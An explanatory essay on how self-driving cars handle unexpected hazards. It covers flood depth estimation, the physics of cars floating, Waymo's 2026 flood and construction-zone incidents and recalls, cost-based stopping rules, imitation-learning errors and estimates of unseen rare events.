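Errors are much smaller on computer-generated floods. In *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery*, Fuad and Qian (2026) used a game engine to render flooded streets with exactly known depths and trained an open model, Llama 3.2 Vision, on these images. A follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Fuad, Qian and Zhu, 2026), reports an average error of 0.40 cm on 16,000 test images, all from the same game engine as the training set. Most of the gain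 came from adding scenes with several vehicles to the training set. Training on single-vehicle scenes alone had left an error of 5.65 cm on multi-vehicle scenes. The researchers think several waterlines in one picture help the model cross-check the depth.

During training, Fuad and Qian also gave the model the tyre height and ground clearance of the car in the picture. On a real street, the software would first have to identify the type of car, which their classifier did correctly 82.5% of the time. The training images only show depths up to 40 cm, so the model never learned to estimate deeper water, but an estimate of 40 cm would be reason enough not to cross.

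On real photographs, Fuad and Qian tested only whether the model could classify scenes as dry, flooded up to about 30 cm, or flooded more deeply. The best version got 98.6% right, compared with 86.6% for an earlier system. They report a test set of 3,034 images, but Fuad and colleagues report the same 98.6% with a test set of 300. Sorting scenes into three categories is much easier than measuring depth in centimetres, and the middle category runs from a thin sheet of water to roughly the depth at which a light car floats.

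In the same test, Fuad and Qian compared asking a model simply for the depth with asking it to work through the picture step by step first. In the smaller of two versions of the model, the step-by-step request raised accuracy on deep water from 83% to 99% but lowered it on dry scenes from 92% to 83%. Much of that improvement came from the model reporting water more often. In the larger version, accuracy on deep water rose from 90% to 100% and accuracy on dry scenes fell by only one point, so the extra steps seemed to improve the judgement itself.

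All of these methods need a visible reference object, and an underpass at night may not contain one. A detailed map offers a way round this. Still water is level, so if the car can locate the edge of the water on a map of the dry road, it knows the height of the whole surface:

depth at any point = height of the road at the water's edge − height of the road at that point

If the water's edge is at an elevation of 12.40 metres on the map and the bottom of the dip is at 11.95, the water is 45 cm deep at the bottom. On a 3% slope, misplacing the edge by one metre changes the calculated depth by only 3 cm. Malone and colleagues recorded four of their five sites dry as well as flooded, partly so that researchers could develop methods that use maps. The calculation fails if the water is flowing fast enough to tilt its surface, and it fails badly if the flood has washed the road away, because the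 map still shows the old road surface.

### How much water a car can take

A car floats when the water it displaces weighs as much as the car. Take a car of 2,100 kg, a plausible weight for a large electric one, and treat it as a flat-bottomed box 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, which gives it a footprint of 8.9 square metres. A cubic metre of water weighs about 1,000 kg, so the car has to displace 2.1 cubic metres:

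depth above the underside = 2.1 / 8.9 = 0.24 metres

The car's underside sits above the road, so its ground clearance adds to the depth of water needed to float it. In the simulated fleet Fuad and Qian used, a sedan had 14 cm of clearance and an SUV 24 cm. The car would float in about 38 cm of water with the sedan's clearance and 48 cm with the SUV's.

A current can push the sedan sideways before the water is deep enough to float it. Each centimetre of water above the underside takes 89 kg off the tyres, and grip falls with the load. In 30 cm of water, the tyres carry about 680 kg, a third of the usual weight. Assuming a drag coefficient of 1 and a tyre friction coefficient of 0.5, a current of about 3 metres per second against the side of the car is then enough to slide it. At 35 cm, it takes 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace.

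The flotation figure is for a watertight box in still water. Real cars leak, so one that floats may settle again as it fills. A car's body has rounded corners and displaces less water than the box, so it needs slightly deeper water to float. The wheels, which the calculation ignores, also displace some water and slightly reduce the depth needed. Four adult passengers add about 3 cm to the floating depth.

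The US National Weather Service warns that 12 inches (30 cm) of rushing water can carry away most cars, and two feet (61 cm) can carry away SUVs and trucks. The 12-inch figure fits the calculation well, because it allows for current and many cars weigh less than 2,100 kg. A 1,400 kg car with a footprint of 8 square metres and the same 14 cm of clearance would float at about 32 cm even in still water. The two-foot figure is too high to use as a limit for the SUV above, which floats at 48 cm.

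Two other dangers start at lower depths. Fuad and Qian estimate that water threatens an electric car's battery once it reaches roughly 15 to 25 cm. A film of water one millimetre thick can also reduce friction between tyre and road by up to 61% at motorway speeds, according to research that Fuad and colleagues cite, so a car that enters a flood fast can lose control in water far too shallow to float it.

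### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

On 20 April 2026, San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain (KSAT, *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road*, 2026). An empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in its recall report to NHTSA that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car into Salado Creek (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). No one was hurt. About two weeks earlier, another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city (Texas Public Radio, 2026).

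The car detected the water but responded wrongly. It is less clear how well the software interpreted what it had detected. The phrase "potentially untraversable" could describe water flagged by a system that doesn't estimate depth or by one that estimated the depth incorrectly. Waymo left the cause field of the form blank. It described the defect only by the cars' behaviour, saying that on higher-speed roads they might slow but not stop when they detected a potentially untraversable flooded lane. It estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect.

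Slowing down is a good response to a pothole or poor visibility, and in shallow water it reduces the risk of skidding. But it doesn't keep a car from floating, because a car floats at the same depth at 10 mph as at 40. Whether a planner should ever slow down instead of stopping depends on how it weighs the risk of stopping on a fast road against the risk of continuing.

Waymo changed its operating limits the same day. Its interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This makes the cars less likely to encounter floodwater, but Waymo described no change to what a car does if it still meets a flood. NHTSA told Waymo in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that it had not supplied a remedy and had to file an amended report. As of late November 2026,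 no amended report with a final remedy appears to be public, though one may exist. By contrast, an updated NHTSA filing for the later recall over freeway construction zones describes finished software changes, and Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

### From Atlanta to San Francisco

Heavy rain hit Atlanta a month after the interim remedy. On 20 May, a Waymo carrying Atlanta Journal-Constitution reporter Rachael Knudsen drove through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded, according to AccuWeather. Videos from the same storms showed a Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. US rules require headlights to be at least 56 cm above the road, so the water was probably near or above the depth at which the SUV in the calculation floats.

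Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes Atlanta as a repeat of San Antonio after a software update had addressed the problem. That goes further than the recall documents, which list only operating limits and map changes in the update. The limits applied to higher-speed roads, and the Atlanta reports don't give the speed limits of the flooded streets. Still, Atlanta shows that restrictions based on weather and location had not kept the cars out of deep water, this time with a passenger on board.

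A Waymo had already made the opposite mistake in early May, when it stopped on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin, Texas, apparently because of water on the road, and blocked traffic. Witnesses said drivers in the next lane had no trouble getting through, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in San Francisco on 18 November. The city centre had 58.7 mm of rain that day, nearly as much as it normally gets in all of November, Infobae reported. At about 10:20 a.m., water was spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how a Waymo stopped in front of the water, blocking one of the few passable lanes. Julia Daniel, a bystander who filmed the scene, wrote that the car was in the shallowest flooded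 lane. No one seems to have published a measured depth for that lane, so the claim rests on her account and the video.

A passenger elsewhere in the city said that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half as it met flooded streets. Another told the San Francisco Chronicle that her car had stopped at a flooded junction while other drivers honked, and that Waymo's staff took half an hour to move it remotely into the right-hand lane. The mayor counted at least five stuck Waymos. The company suspended the service late that morning, and again on 23 November before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

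Some of those stops may well have been right. One of the Waymos stopped on Bayshore Boulevard, and that same morning firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater at Bayshore and Alemany. Water in part of the Mission District reportedly reached about three feet. Engadget called the cars "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water. A car that has taken in water and broken down can look the same from the pavement as one waiting in front of a puddle, but the first has made the San Antonio mistake and the second the Austin one.

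Waymo may have made its cars more cautious between May and November, but the incidents don't establish it. The Atlanta cars drove into water after the Austin car had refused to, and the roads, the rainfall and probably the software were different each time.

### Two errors from one estimate

When judging whether to cross a flooded road, a self-driving car can err by entering deep water or by refusing to cross shallow water. With a given sensor, a company can usually reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. The depth errors reported above show how strong this trade-off is.

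Suppose a company sets a depth limit of 30 cm and wants its car to enter water of exactly that depth no more than one time in 20. Liu and colleagues' depth estimates from real photographs had an average error of 8.75 cm. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true depth, their standard deviation is about 11 cm, and one in 20 will be at least 18 cm too low. The car therefore has to refuse any water it estimates to be deeper than 12 cm. But when the water is really 10 cm deep, the estimate will exceed 12 cm about 43% of the time, and the car will block the road at a puddle it could have crossed slowly.

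With an average error of 2 cm, the car could accept any water it estimated at up to 26 cm deep, and it would almost never refuse the 10 cm puddle. If the limit were 15 cm, the lower end of the range for battery trouble, the present error of 8.75 cm would force the car to refuse all the water it found. Fuad and colleagues write that operators routinely exclude flooded roads from the operational design domain because current perception systems can't estimate depth. That seems a rational choice given these errors. Adding caution to the planner probably would not have solved the problem on Oak Street. To reduce both wrong crossings and wrong refusals, the car needs a better depth estimate.

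Software can improve its depth estimate without a better sensor by combining several sources of evidence. Errors in a single photograph probably share causes, such as a misjudged waterline, so analyzing it twice helps little. A second source with unrelated errors, such as the mapped height of the road, helps more. If two independent estimates each have a standard deviation of 11 cm, their average has a standard deviation of about 8 cm.

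### What a driver would look at

Human drivers don't have a depth gauge either, so they judge a flooded road by combining weak clues. Software can already read many of these clues.

| Clue | What a driver learns from it | What software can use now |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels and doors of cars in the water | Depth where those cars are standing | Depth models compare the waterline with the wheel, as in the work of Liu and colleagues |
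| Cars coming out on the far side | The lane is passable, at least for a car of that height | Tracking software already records the position and speed of nearby vehicles |
| Kerbs and hydrants | Depth near the edge of the road | Both are among the reference objects that Liu and colleagues supplied, and detailed maps contain kerbs |
| Ripples, drifting debris, spouting manholes | Speed and direction of the current | Very little, since the depth models above give no current |
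| Rainfall over the past hour | Whether the water is likely to be rising | Weather gauges, radar and official flood alerts |
| Memory of which dips flood | Where to expect deep water | Map exclusions, which Waymo used in its interim remedy |

The largest gap in these methods is that they can't measure the current. Fuad and Qian, Fuad and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all work from single pictures, which can't show how fast water is moving. Liu and colleagues suggest extending their method to video, but to check that estimates are consistent and to follow short-term changes in depth, not to measure the current. A car's cameras record video, so software could in principle track foam or leaves on the surface to estimate the water's speed. A depth estimate alone might have been misleading in San Antonio, because a current can move a car in water too shallow to float it.

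A company can easily store local knowledge about which roads flood, but keeping it current is hard. Barmann calls a stretch of Harrison Street in San Francisco notoriously flood-prone, and a company could mark it on a map in minutes. Water coming up through the manholes on Oak Street is harder to anticipate. Fuad and Qian note that navigation services mostly carry reports that a road is open or closed, often late and without the water's depth. As a possible substitute, they collected 676 pictures of flooding in Detroit from TikTok videos. The videos were posted over nearly ten years, so the collection shows that such pictures exist, but not that they would arrive in time.

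Other traffic is probably the most useful clue in a city, and in Austin it would have been a reason to keep going. But a pickup truck getting through is little evidence that a sedan with half the clearance can. Human drivers also misjudge floodwater, sometimes fatally, so seeing a car drive in is weak evidence unless it also comes out the other side.

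## Choosing an action in an unfamiliar scene

After a car detects an aircraft or a sheet of water, its software has to predict how everything will move and then choose a path. It can choose badly even with excellent sensors, because the prediction depends on how the software classifies the object, and the path depends on how the planner weighs one danger against another.

### Forecasting movement by type

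Prediction software usually works from an object's category and its recent movement. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presented a collection of Waymo's recorded traffic that researchers use to train and compare such software. A program gets about one second of past movement and has to forecast the next eight seconds for three types of road user: vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

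An object's type can shape the forecast from the start. In *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2022) grouped the points that vehicles in the training data had reached by the end of the forecast period into 64 typical destinations, and did the same for pedestrians and cyclists. For a new vehicle, their network starts with the 64 vehicle destinations, estimates the probability of each from the vehicle's track, the map and the surrounding traffic, and refines the path towards it. In eight seconds, a pedestrian may walk about 12 metres in any direction, while a car on a freeway covers more than 200 metres, nearly all of it forwards.

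Suppose an aircraft lands ahead of the car, moving in the same direction as the traffic, and the software labels it a truck. Trucks on an open freeway mostly hold their speed, so the planner predicts that the aircraft will continue at 33 metres per second and travel 132 metres in the next four seconds. If it slows at 4 metres per second squared as it slides, it will travel only 100 metres, and the gap in front of the car will be 32 metres shorter than the planner allowed for.

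Frequent updates repair much of this error. When an object slows steadily, a constant-speed forecast is wrong by

error = ½ × deceleration × time²

which is only half a metre when the forecast looks half a second ahead. The software makes a new forecast many times a second, and the aircraft's own track will soon show that it is slowing hard. But a car at freeway speed needs about six seconds to stop, so it needs a forecast that holds up several seconds ahead, and those are the forecasts that a wrong label damages most.

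A correct label can also lead to a wrong prediction. A sedan adrift in floodwater is still a car, but it may be moving sideways, which a car with its tyres on the road cannot do for long. Some forecasting programs assume that vehicles move only in ways that steered wheels allow. Such a program would predict the drifting sedan's path less accurately than a simpler one that extends its current motion in a straight line.

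If the software cannot identify an object, it can still estimate where the object could physically move. An object that might accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared in any direction could be up to 2.5 metres from where its present motion would take it after one second, 10 metres after two seconds, and 40 metres after four. A four-lane carriageway is about 15 metres wide, so a planner that tries to avoid every place the object might reach will treat the whole road as blocked from about two seconds ahead.

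Knowing that the object is an aircraft without power makes the region it could reach much smaller. It can't speed up in level flight or climb away, and its pilot can turn only gently near the ground. A driver who knows this has more space to plan a path through than a machine that has only the object's position and speed, even when the machine measures both far more accurately.

### The expected-cost stopping rule

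Because forecasts come with probabilities, a planner can compare paths by their expected penalty, which is the sum of each possible outcome's penalty multiplied by its probability. If engineers assign a collision a penalty of 1,000 and a path has a 1% chance of one, the collision risk adds 10 to that path's expected penalty. The planner picks the path with the lowest total.

At a flooded road, the simplest choice is between carrying on and stopping. Let p be the chance that the road is impassable, L the loss if the car drives in and it is, and c the cost of stopping. That last cost covers the delay, the blocked lane and the chance that another vehicle hits the car from behind. Carrying on costs p × L on average. Stopping costs c, assuming that it avoids the loss altogether. The planner should therefore stop when

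p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

These numbers are illustrative, and no company has published its own. If L = 1,000 and c = 20, the threshold is 20 / 1,000 = 0.02, so the car should stop if there is more than a 2% chance that the road is impassable.

With a threshold this low, most stops will look unnecessary afterwards. If the car stops at 100 stretches of water that each have a 3% chance of being impassable, about 97 will have been passable. Bystanders who see other drivers get through will reasonably conclude that the software is too cautious, even though it is following the rule correctly.

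A real planner can also slow down. Suppose slowing costs 5, and the planner's cost model assumes that it cuts the loss by 80%. The expected cost of slowing is then

5 + 0.2 × p × 1,000

Slowing is better than carrying on once p exceeds about 0.006, and stopping is better than slowing only when p exceeds 0.075. Adding slowing as a middle option nearly quadruples the threshold for stopping. The table starts with a true p of 0.10, where stopping is the best choice, and then changes one estimate at a time.

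| Planner's estimates (illustrative) | Carry on | Slow down | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10, c = 20 | 100 | 25 | 20 | Stop |
| p misjudged as 0.03 | 30 | 11 | 20 | Slow down |
| c misjudged as 60 | 100 | 25 | 60 | Slow down |
| Slowing assumed to cut the loss by 90% | 100 | 15 | 20 | Slow down |

Any one of these errors makes the car slow down and keep going. If the water is deep enough to float the car, slowing doesn't reduce the harm at all, so the true expected loss from slowing is 5 + 100 = 105, the worst of the three choices. The defect Waymo reported to NHTSA after the San Antonio flood is equally consistent with each error in the table.

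A better argument for slowing is that it postpones the decision. At 40 mph, a car must decide whether to stop about 32 metres before it reaches the water. At 20 mph, it can wait until it is 8 metres away, where a camera has a much clearer view of the surface. This helps only if the planner repeats the calculation as evidence comes in and can still choose to stop at the end, rather than treating lower speed as the whole response.

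It is hard to know whether p is right. Engineers can check an estimate by counting how often the predicted event happens. To tell whether the true rate behind a 3% estimate is 3% or 10%, they would need something like a hundred flooded roads that the software had rated at 3%, and a record of which were passable. No company wants to collect that record by driving into the water. It could measure the depth after its cars had stopped, but that would leave out the flooded roads where they didn't stop.

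The penalty for stopping, c, also depends on the situation. On a freeway, it should be high while traffic is moving freely and much lower once an aircraft has come down ahead and everyone is braking. Drivers make this adjustment without noticing, but a planner makes it only if its engineers or its training have linked c to what is happening around the car.

Engineers could replace the weighing with an absolute rule, such as never entering water of unknown depth. In the formula, this makes L infinite, so the threshold falls to zero and the car stops at every puddle whose depth it can't determine. Absolute rules suit dangers that software can identify reliably, and software can't yet reliably identify floodwater.

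### Why small errors grow in copied driving

In many planners, a network trained by imitation learning chooses the path, without this explicit calculation of costs. The network learns from recordings of human drivers, and competent drivers seldom get into bad situations. For example, they rarely end up half a metre from a line of cones with the car pointing at it, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of that position.

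Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated the worst case for this problem. Let e be the chance, at each step, that the network chooses differently from the human driver in the situations that the driver recorded, and let T be the number of steps. If the car recovered immediately from each error, the expected number of bad steps would be e × T.

But suppose a single error takes the car into a situation missing from its training data, where it gets every later step wrong as well. An error at the first step then costs T, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on down to 1. Adding these up, and weighting each by e, gives at most

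e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = e × T(T + 1) / 2

This grows with the square of T. Ross and Bagnell proved the simpler ceiling of T²e on the extra cost.

A network that makes ten decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a thousand, makes T = 100 decisions in ten seconds. In that time it averages 0.1 bad decisions if it recovers instantly from each error and about 5 if it never recovers, with an upper bound of 10. Over twenty seconds, the average with recovery doubles to 0.2, while the average without it roughly quadruples to nearly 20 and the upper bound rises to 40. A network that looks 99.9% accurate when engineers compare it with recordings one step at a time may therefore still drive badly.

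Few real cars behave like this worst case, because a small drift on a straight road is easy to correct and developers usually add separate checks for collisions and lane departures. But the result explains why a low error on recorded driving is weak evidence of safe driving.

The error rate e comes from recorded driving, so it doesn't show how often the network will choose badly in front of a landing aircraft. That scene is unfamiliar from the first step, even though the network has made no mistake. Teaching the network to recover from its own errors helps only if the emergency resembles a situation those errors produced.

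The most direct remedy is to train the network on corrections. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a way to do this, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Engineers train a network on human driving, let it drive, and record the situations it gets into. A human expert then marks what the car should have done in each one. The engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. If an expert can recover from any single mistake within, say, five bad steps, the expected number of extra bad steps is at most roughly 5 × T × e. For the ten-second drive, that is 0.5 instead of 10, provided that the network's error rate is still e in the situations it gets itself into.

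Some corrective data can be artificial. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo reported that plain imitation was not good enough for complex driving, even with 30 million examples. They altered recorded drives to place the car off its proper path so that it had to return. During training, they also penalised collisions and driving off the road.

The other standard remedy is closed-loop reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in a simulator where its choices affect what it encounters next, and it receives rewards or penalties for the results. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that combining imitation with this kind of training led to over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone in the most difficult scenarios. Imitation alone was already good in easy scenarios that the recordings covered well.

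Reinforcement learning still needs the stopping rule in another form, because someone has to set the penalty for a collision relative to the penalty for blocking a lane. If those penalties are wrong, the network will thoroughly learn the wrong priority.

### Recall 26E035

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones shows how hard it is to trace a bad choice to its source. According to Waymo's filings with NHTSA, its vehicles entered construction zones in Phoenix six times, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. All six zones had been planned in advance. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes.

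Those changes did not prevent the seven Bay Area incursions on 18 May. The committee imposed new restrictions the following day. On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles able to drive on freeways without a driver.

That May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo when it entered a construction zone. Slade told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. In a post quoted in SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), Slade wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and swerved around large trucks.

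If Slade was right about the speed, the planner may have been treating the closed lane as an ordinary empty one, where driving faster reduces delay. It may also have been moving the car away from something else. *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, suggests that the cars may have been going around backed-up traffic. That would fit Waymo's statement that the software wrongly prioritized avoiding "other freeway hazards", but Waymo has not identified those hazards.

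Besides changing recognition, priorities and speed, the June remedy improves the software's response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, according to the amended filing that Waymo sent to NHTSA on 2 July. Outside the car, Waymo changed how it identifies planned construction and allowed remote staff to do more to help a car that has entered a construction zone. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, and every driverless car had it by 29 June.

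In the filing, Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, but press reports give a later date. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* gives the same date and quotes a spokesperson saying the company was "welcoming riders on freeways again". Service was to restart in Phoenix, then in other cities.

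Both dates are probably right. Most likely, cars went back to freeways without paying passengers in late June, and public rides followed about five weeks later. Waymo doesn't appear to have confirmed this.

When Waymo returned to freeways in July, it said in a statement reported by Gizmodo that it was resuming operations "including areas with construction". It was relying on the new software to handle these areas, though it also told reporters that it had improved its routing.

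### The November incursions and the freeway order

The three Waymos that entered the closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November were part of a longer run of incidents. Citing Waymo's newer recall, 26E086, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

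The freeway order that California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued on 11 November applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits in the state, one for deployment and one for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department said the Burlingame incursion happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as ABC News reported in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

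To have the order lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the company's own nationwide pause was its second since it launched freeway service in 2025.

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November without a finished remedy. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo says the defect may cause a car, in unusual circumstances, to enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

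Waymo's cars had 13 incidents on three days in April and May, before the June software, and 11 between 1 October and 9 November. The later incidents show that the software did not fully fix the problem, although Waymo had judged it good enough to carry passengers through areas with construction. The counts don't show whether the software helped, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many construction zones its cars passed correctly in either period. Freeway service had also expanded to Austin in September, so the software may have made each encounter safer while the number of encounters grew.

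### Recognition, priority or reasoning

The stopping rule helps to explain why Waymo's "and/or" is so hard to resolve from outside. Suppose a car must choose between staying in its lane, with some hazard ahead, and moving into a lane that may be closed. Let q be the software's estimate that the lane is closed, B the cost the planner attaches to driving in a closed lane, and h the cost of staying with the hazard. The car moves over when

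q × B < h

With an illustrative h of 12, a car whose software is 95% certain that the lane is closed will still enter it if a mis-set priority makes B only 10, because 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which is less than h. A car with a sensible B of 100 will also enter if weak recognition leaves its software with only a 10% probability of a closure, because 0.1 × 100 = 10. With q at 0.95 and B at 100, the product is 95 and the car stays where it is.

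Waymo's engineers can distinguish between these explanations using the car's logs. The simplest check is to look up q at the moment the car moved over. They can also replay the incident in simulation and manually mark the lane as closed. If the simulated car then stays out, the original software failed to recognise the closure, and if it still enters, the priority was wrong. The car may have both faults, so the engineers would also need to run the replay with the priority corrected and the recognition unchanged.

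Missing reasoning is harder to test for because it may look exactly like weak recognition in the logs, with q too low in both cases. The difference appears when a closure looks unfamiliar. A network that has learned what cones and closure signs look like may fail when a road crew blocks a lane with parked lorries and flares. A driver who has never seen that arrangement can still work out what it means, partly by noticing that traffic is queuing in one lane while nobody uses the empty lane beside it. A simple planner would treat the empty lane as the better choice, but the other drivers probably have a reason to avoid it.

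A fair test would therefore vary a scene's appearance separately from its meaning. Engineers could build road closures from objects absent from the training data, and scenes with many cones but no closure, such as cones stacked on the shoulder. Software that has only learned what closures usually look like should do badly on both. If a system did well on both, it would hardly matter for safety whether engineers could identify a reasoning step in it.

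The public evidence is thin, but it favours some explanations over others. Waymo wrote that its cars "did not recognize" the ramp-closure signs in the Phoenix incidents, and it mentioned no competing hazard. Waymo's description suggests weak recognition. A wrong priority could also explain the Bay Area incidents, but only those.

TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that construction zones should not count as unexpected, since they are a daily feature of American freeways. This is a strong objection, because Waymo can record as many of these zones as it likes, and failure at something so common looks more like unfinished engineering than a lack of common sense. But crews arrange each zone differently and may move it overnight, so a system that has encountered thousands of closures can still depend on features that the next one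 lacks.

The November incidents are some evidence that a mis-set priority was not the whole problem. Waymo had already given construction zones more weight in June, so if nothing else had been wrong, similar scenes should have caused little further trouble. This evidence is limited because a planner has many weights, and a change that corrects its response to one combination of hazards can leave its response to another wrong. The incidents are stronger evidence that the June improvements in recognition did not carry over to every kind of closure.

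The cars also kept driving after they entered, which is more revealing. On entry, a car may have had only a few cones as evidence. A few hundred metres later there could be workers, machines and more cones, all of which should raise q. If q stayed low in the logs, the software was failing to combine the evidence, which is close to what people mean by a lack of situational reasoning. If q rose and the car kept going, the planner either had no good alternative or penalised stopping in a work zone too heavily. Stopping there is a difficult choice because a stationary car can block the crew's vehicles or be hit by one.

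Waymo's school-bus recall has a similar history. In its filing, published by NHTSA, Waymo mentions features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that two goals may have conflicted there too. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked, because most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. The failure of both remedies makes it less plausible that each problem was a single wrong number, but it doesn't show that only a system with general reasoning could have avoided them.

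According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Whenever a specialist has to take over near a closure, the company gets a recording of what the car was about to do and what the specialist did instead. Its engineers can use the recording as corrective data, and can also replay it with the lane marked as closed to find out which part of the software was at fault.

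## Whether more driving data and simulation can cover the unexpected

If engineers collect enough corrective recordings like these, or generate them in a simulator, there might be few emergencies that the software hasn't been trained on in some form. Whether they can collect or generate enough depends mostly on how many kinds of rare event there are and how rare each one is.

### The long-tail argument

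The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2016 that more driving data and simulation can't cover the unexpected. He published *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* in 2023, shortly after a driverless car got stuck in concrete. In it, he writes that nobody can list every odd thing that happens on roads, and that machine learning works well only where a situation resembles the training data. For example, a driver who has seen few parades still notices that the street is full of people and decides to wait, while software that has learned to recognise individuals may fail to make sense of the crowd.

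Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, uses a lottery to explain why rare events are missing from driving data. Someone who studies a million Powerball tickets to learn what they pay will almost certainly find no grand prize, because the odds are 1 in 292 million. Even a large, honestly collected sample can therefore miss the most important outcome. Similarly, each kind of rare event that could cause a severe crash is unlikely to be in the training data, but there are so many kinds that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

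Many of these events involve only ordinary things. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign to a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. After stopping, a car should proceed in the first case once the way is clear, but in the second it should wait until the worker turns the sign. Fifty ordinary features that a scene might contain can form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four. Most combinations need no special response, but engineers can't tell in advance which ones do.

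Waymo filed another recall, over one such combination, on the same day as its recall over closed freeway lanes. According to The Straits Times, a Waymo followed an officer's directions at a junction, something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Officers, hand signals and blocked views are all common. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

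The reply to Koopman and Marcus is that more data and simulation leave fewer situations uncovered. A company can retrain its software on one car's experience and update the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who survives a strange event teaches almost nobody else. By February 2026, Waymo had nearly 200 million driverless miles and billions of simulated miles to learn from (Waymo, 2026). Marcus concedes that these cars handle snow and rain better than they did in 2016. Koopman agrees that developers don't need to catch every edge case, only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, but he thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

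### Estimating what nobody has seen

It sounds impossible to measure how much is missing from a set of observations, but there is a simple estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a company has logged N surprises and sorted them into types, and f₁ of those types have occurred exactly once. Then

chance that the next surprise is of a new type ≈ f₁ / N

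If 300 of 1,000 logged surprises are the only ones of their type, the chance is about 30%.

This works because the next real surprise is in nearly the same position as one picked at random from the 1,000. Of those 1,000 surprises, 300 are the only one of their type, so one picked at random has a 30% chance of having no match among the other 999. The next real surprise therefore has about a 30% chance of being a new type.

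The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied the method to motion recordings from wearable sensors. Sorting one set of recordings by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and adding movement intensity raised it to 78. Each time, a larger share of the data belonged to types with few examples. The paper found similar gaps in hospital records but didn't test driving data.

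Whether an aircraft lying across three lanes is a new type of event depends on whether engineers sort events by object or by a broader category such as "large obstacle blocking the carriageway", which would make it familiar. For safety, scenes belong to the same type if the software handles them alike, and nobody can tell that from a list of labels. A system that generalises well has fewer types to learn, so its tail of rare types is effectively shorter. The main weakness of arguments that simply count strange events is that the count depends partly on the software.

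The basic estimate also ignores harm. If 30% of surprises are of new types, but nearly all of those are minor, such as odd hats and fallen branches, the company has little to worry about. Pal and colleagues define a second version of the estimate that weights each type by its consequences. Engineers can use it only when they can estimate those consequences, which is hard for a type that has never occurred.

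Another simple formula helps when an event has not happened at all. If an event occurs at a steady average rate r per mile, the chance of getting through n miles without one is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% gives

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3 / n

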